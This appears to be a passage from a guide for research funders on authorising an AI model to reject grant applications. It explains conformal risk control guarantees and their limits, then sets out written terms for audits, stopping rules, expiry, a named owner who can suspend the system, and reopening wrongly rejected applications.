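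A person signing an authorisation can take little comfort from an average over funders that might have existed. The funder can set a stricter threshold that rejects only 1 of the 100 old applications instead of 4. It can then be at least 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 5 per cent, but the model will decide fewer cases. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) takes another approach and controls the average of the worst outcomes instead of the average of all of them.

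The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which uses the method to design automatic controllers, defines this as a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. For grants, a fundable application from the next call must be as likely as an old one to land at any given place in the ranking. That may stop being true if applicants start writing with AI or the funder changes the criteria, and the guarantee would then no longer hold. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that aren't exchangeable, but a funder can't know in advance how much the next call will differ.

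It can at least look for signs of change. Suppose the threshold rejected 600 of 1,000 old applications and rejects 680 of 1,000 new ones. That jump is too large to be chance, so people should read the extra rejections before anyone relies on the old threshold. A steady rejection rate is weaker evidence that the threshold still works, because the model could reject the same number of applications but the wrong ones.

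The loss must also never rise when the setting gets more cautious. The share of fundable applications that the model rejects meets this condition, because lowering the threshold can't add rejections. But the share of rejections that are fundable can rise. If the model rejects 100 applications, 2 of them fundable, that share is 2 per cent. A lower threshold might reject only 50, including the same 2, which raises the share to 4 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without this condition, the actual loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, so a developer who applies the method to a measure that doesn't meet it may be offering no guarantee.

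The 5 per cent limit applies to all groups combined, so it could be exceeded within one. The funder can run the procedure separately for each group, but a group with only 19 known fundable applications gets a threshold that rejects none of them. If the 100 applications are all past winners, the guarantee doesn't cover good work that panels used to turn down.

### What to put in writing

The authorisation should be a document that someone can later check the system against. Here is an example for a funder whose model rejects 600 of 1,000 applications:

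| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The model may reject applications at the first stage of one named scheme. People read any proposal in an untested field and any that mentions illness. |
| Version | The exact model, prompt, threshold and file format used in the shadow trial |
| Overall limit | No more than 10 fundable applications among 600 rejections, at 95 per cent confidence |
| Group limit | No listed group loses more than 10 per cent of its fundable applications, at 95 per cent confidence. People read all applications from groups too small to test. |
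| Audit | Full review of 150 random rejections in every call, before the letters go out |
| Stopping rule | If the audit finds one fundable application, reviewers read 150 more. If they find a second, automatic rejection stops and people read everything. |
| Expiry | After 12 months or two calls, whichever comes first |
| Owner | A named member of staff who can suspend the system without asking anyone |
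| Reopening | The funder keeps all applications and outputs for five years, and sets money aside for applicants it wrongly rejected. |

The limits apply to the upper end of the range, not to the number of mistakes found. Otherwise a funder could meet them by auditing three applications and finding no mistakes.

A stopping rule can be too nervous or too slow. This table compares the example's two-step rule with two simpler ones, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes:

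| Fundable applications among the 600 | Stops at the first find | Two-step rule | Stops at the third find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 19% | 0% |
| 10 | 95% | 94% | 48% |
| 20 | over 99% | over 99% | 91% |

Waiting for three mistakes before stopping a system misses one at the limit about half the time. Stopping at the first mistake catches nearly all the bad systems, but it also shuts down a system with only two mistakes 44 per cent of the time. The two-step rule catches almost as many bad systems and stops less than half as many good ones, though it occasionally requires an extra 150 reviews.

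The funder also needs reviewers who can take over if the system stops in the middle of a call. Without them, staff will be under great pressure to explain away the second mistake.

The funder should also suspend the system, without waiting for an audit, if the vendor updates it, the rejection rate changes suddenly or applicants are found to have a way to trick it. *Funding by Algorithm* recommends letting users report errors as they notice them, which may reveal problems between audits. It also recommends a *model card*, a standard record of a model's purpose, training data, test results and risks, along with a log of every change. Citing a particular card in the authorisation makes clear which version the funder approved.

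The handbook also advises funders to retrain their models periodically and compare them with newer ones. That is sensible, but a funder that retrains every year, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does, needs a new authorisation for each call. When an authorisation expires, people should go back to reading applications by default, so that continuing to use the AI system requires a new, signed decision.

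*Funding by Algorithm* suggests a dedicated oversight body, such as an internal board or a working group on AI. Such a body is useful for reviewing audits, but a board that meets quarterly can't stop a system on the day the second mistake turns up. The named owner can, and that person shouldn't be the developer or anyone whose targets depend on the time the model saves.

Funders are most likely to leave out the term on reopening past decisions, because reopening them is expensive. Suppose the audit finds two fundable applications after the letters have gone out. The funder should then have people read every application that the same version of the system rejected, including those from earlier calls, and offer the good ones a place in the next panel meeting or a share of the reserved money. A funder that has planned for this can start as soon as its audit finds the problem, rather than waiting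 for a public protest, as CRANE did.
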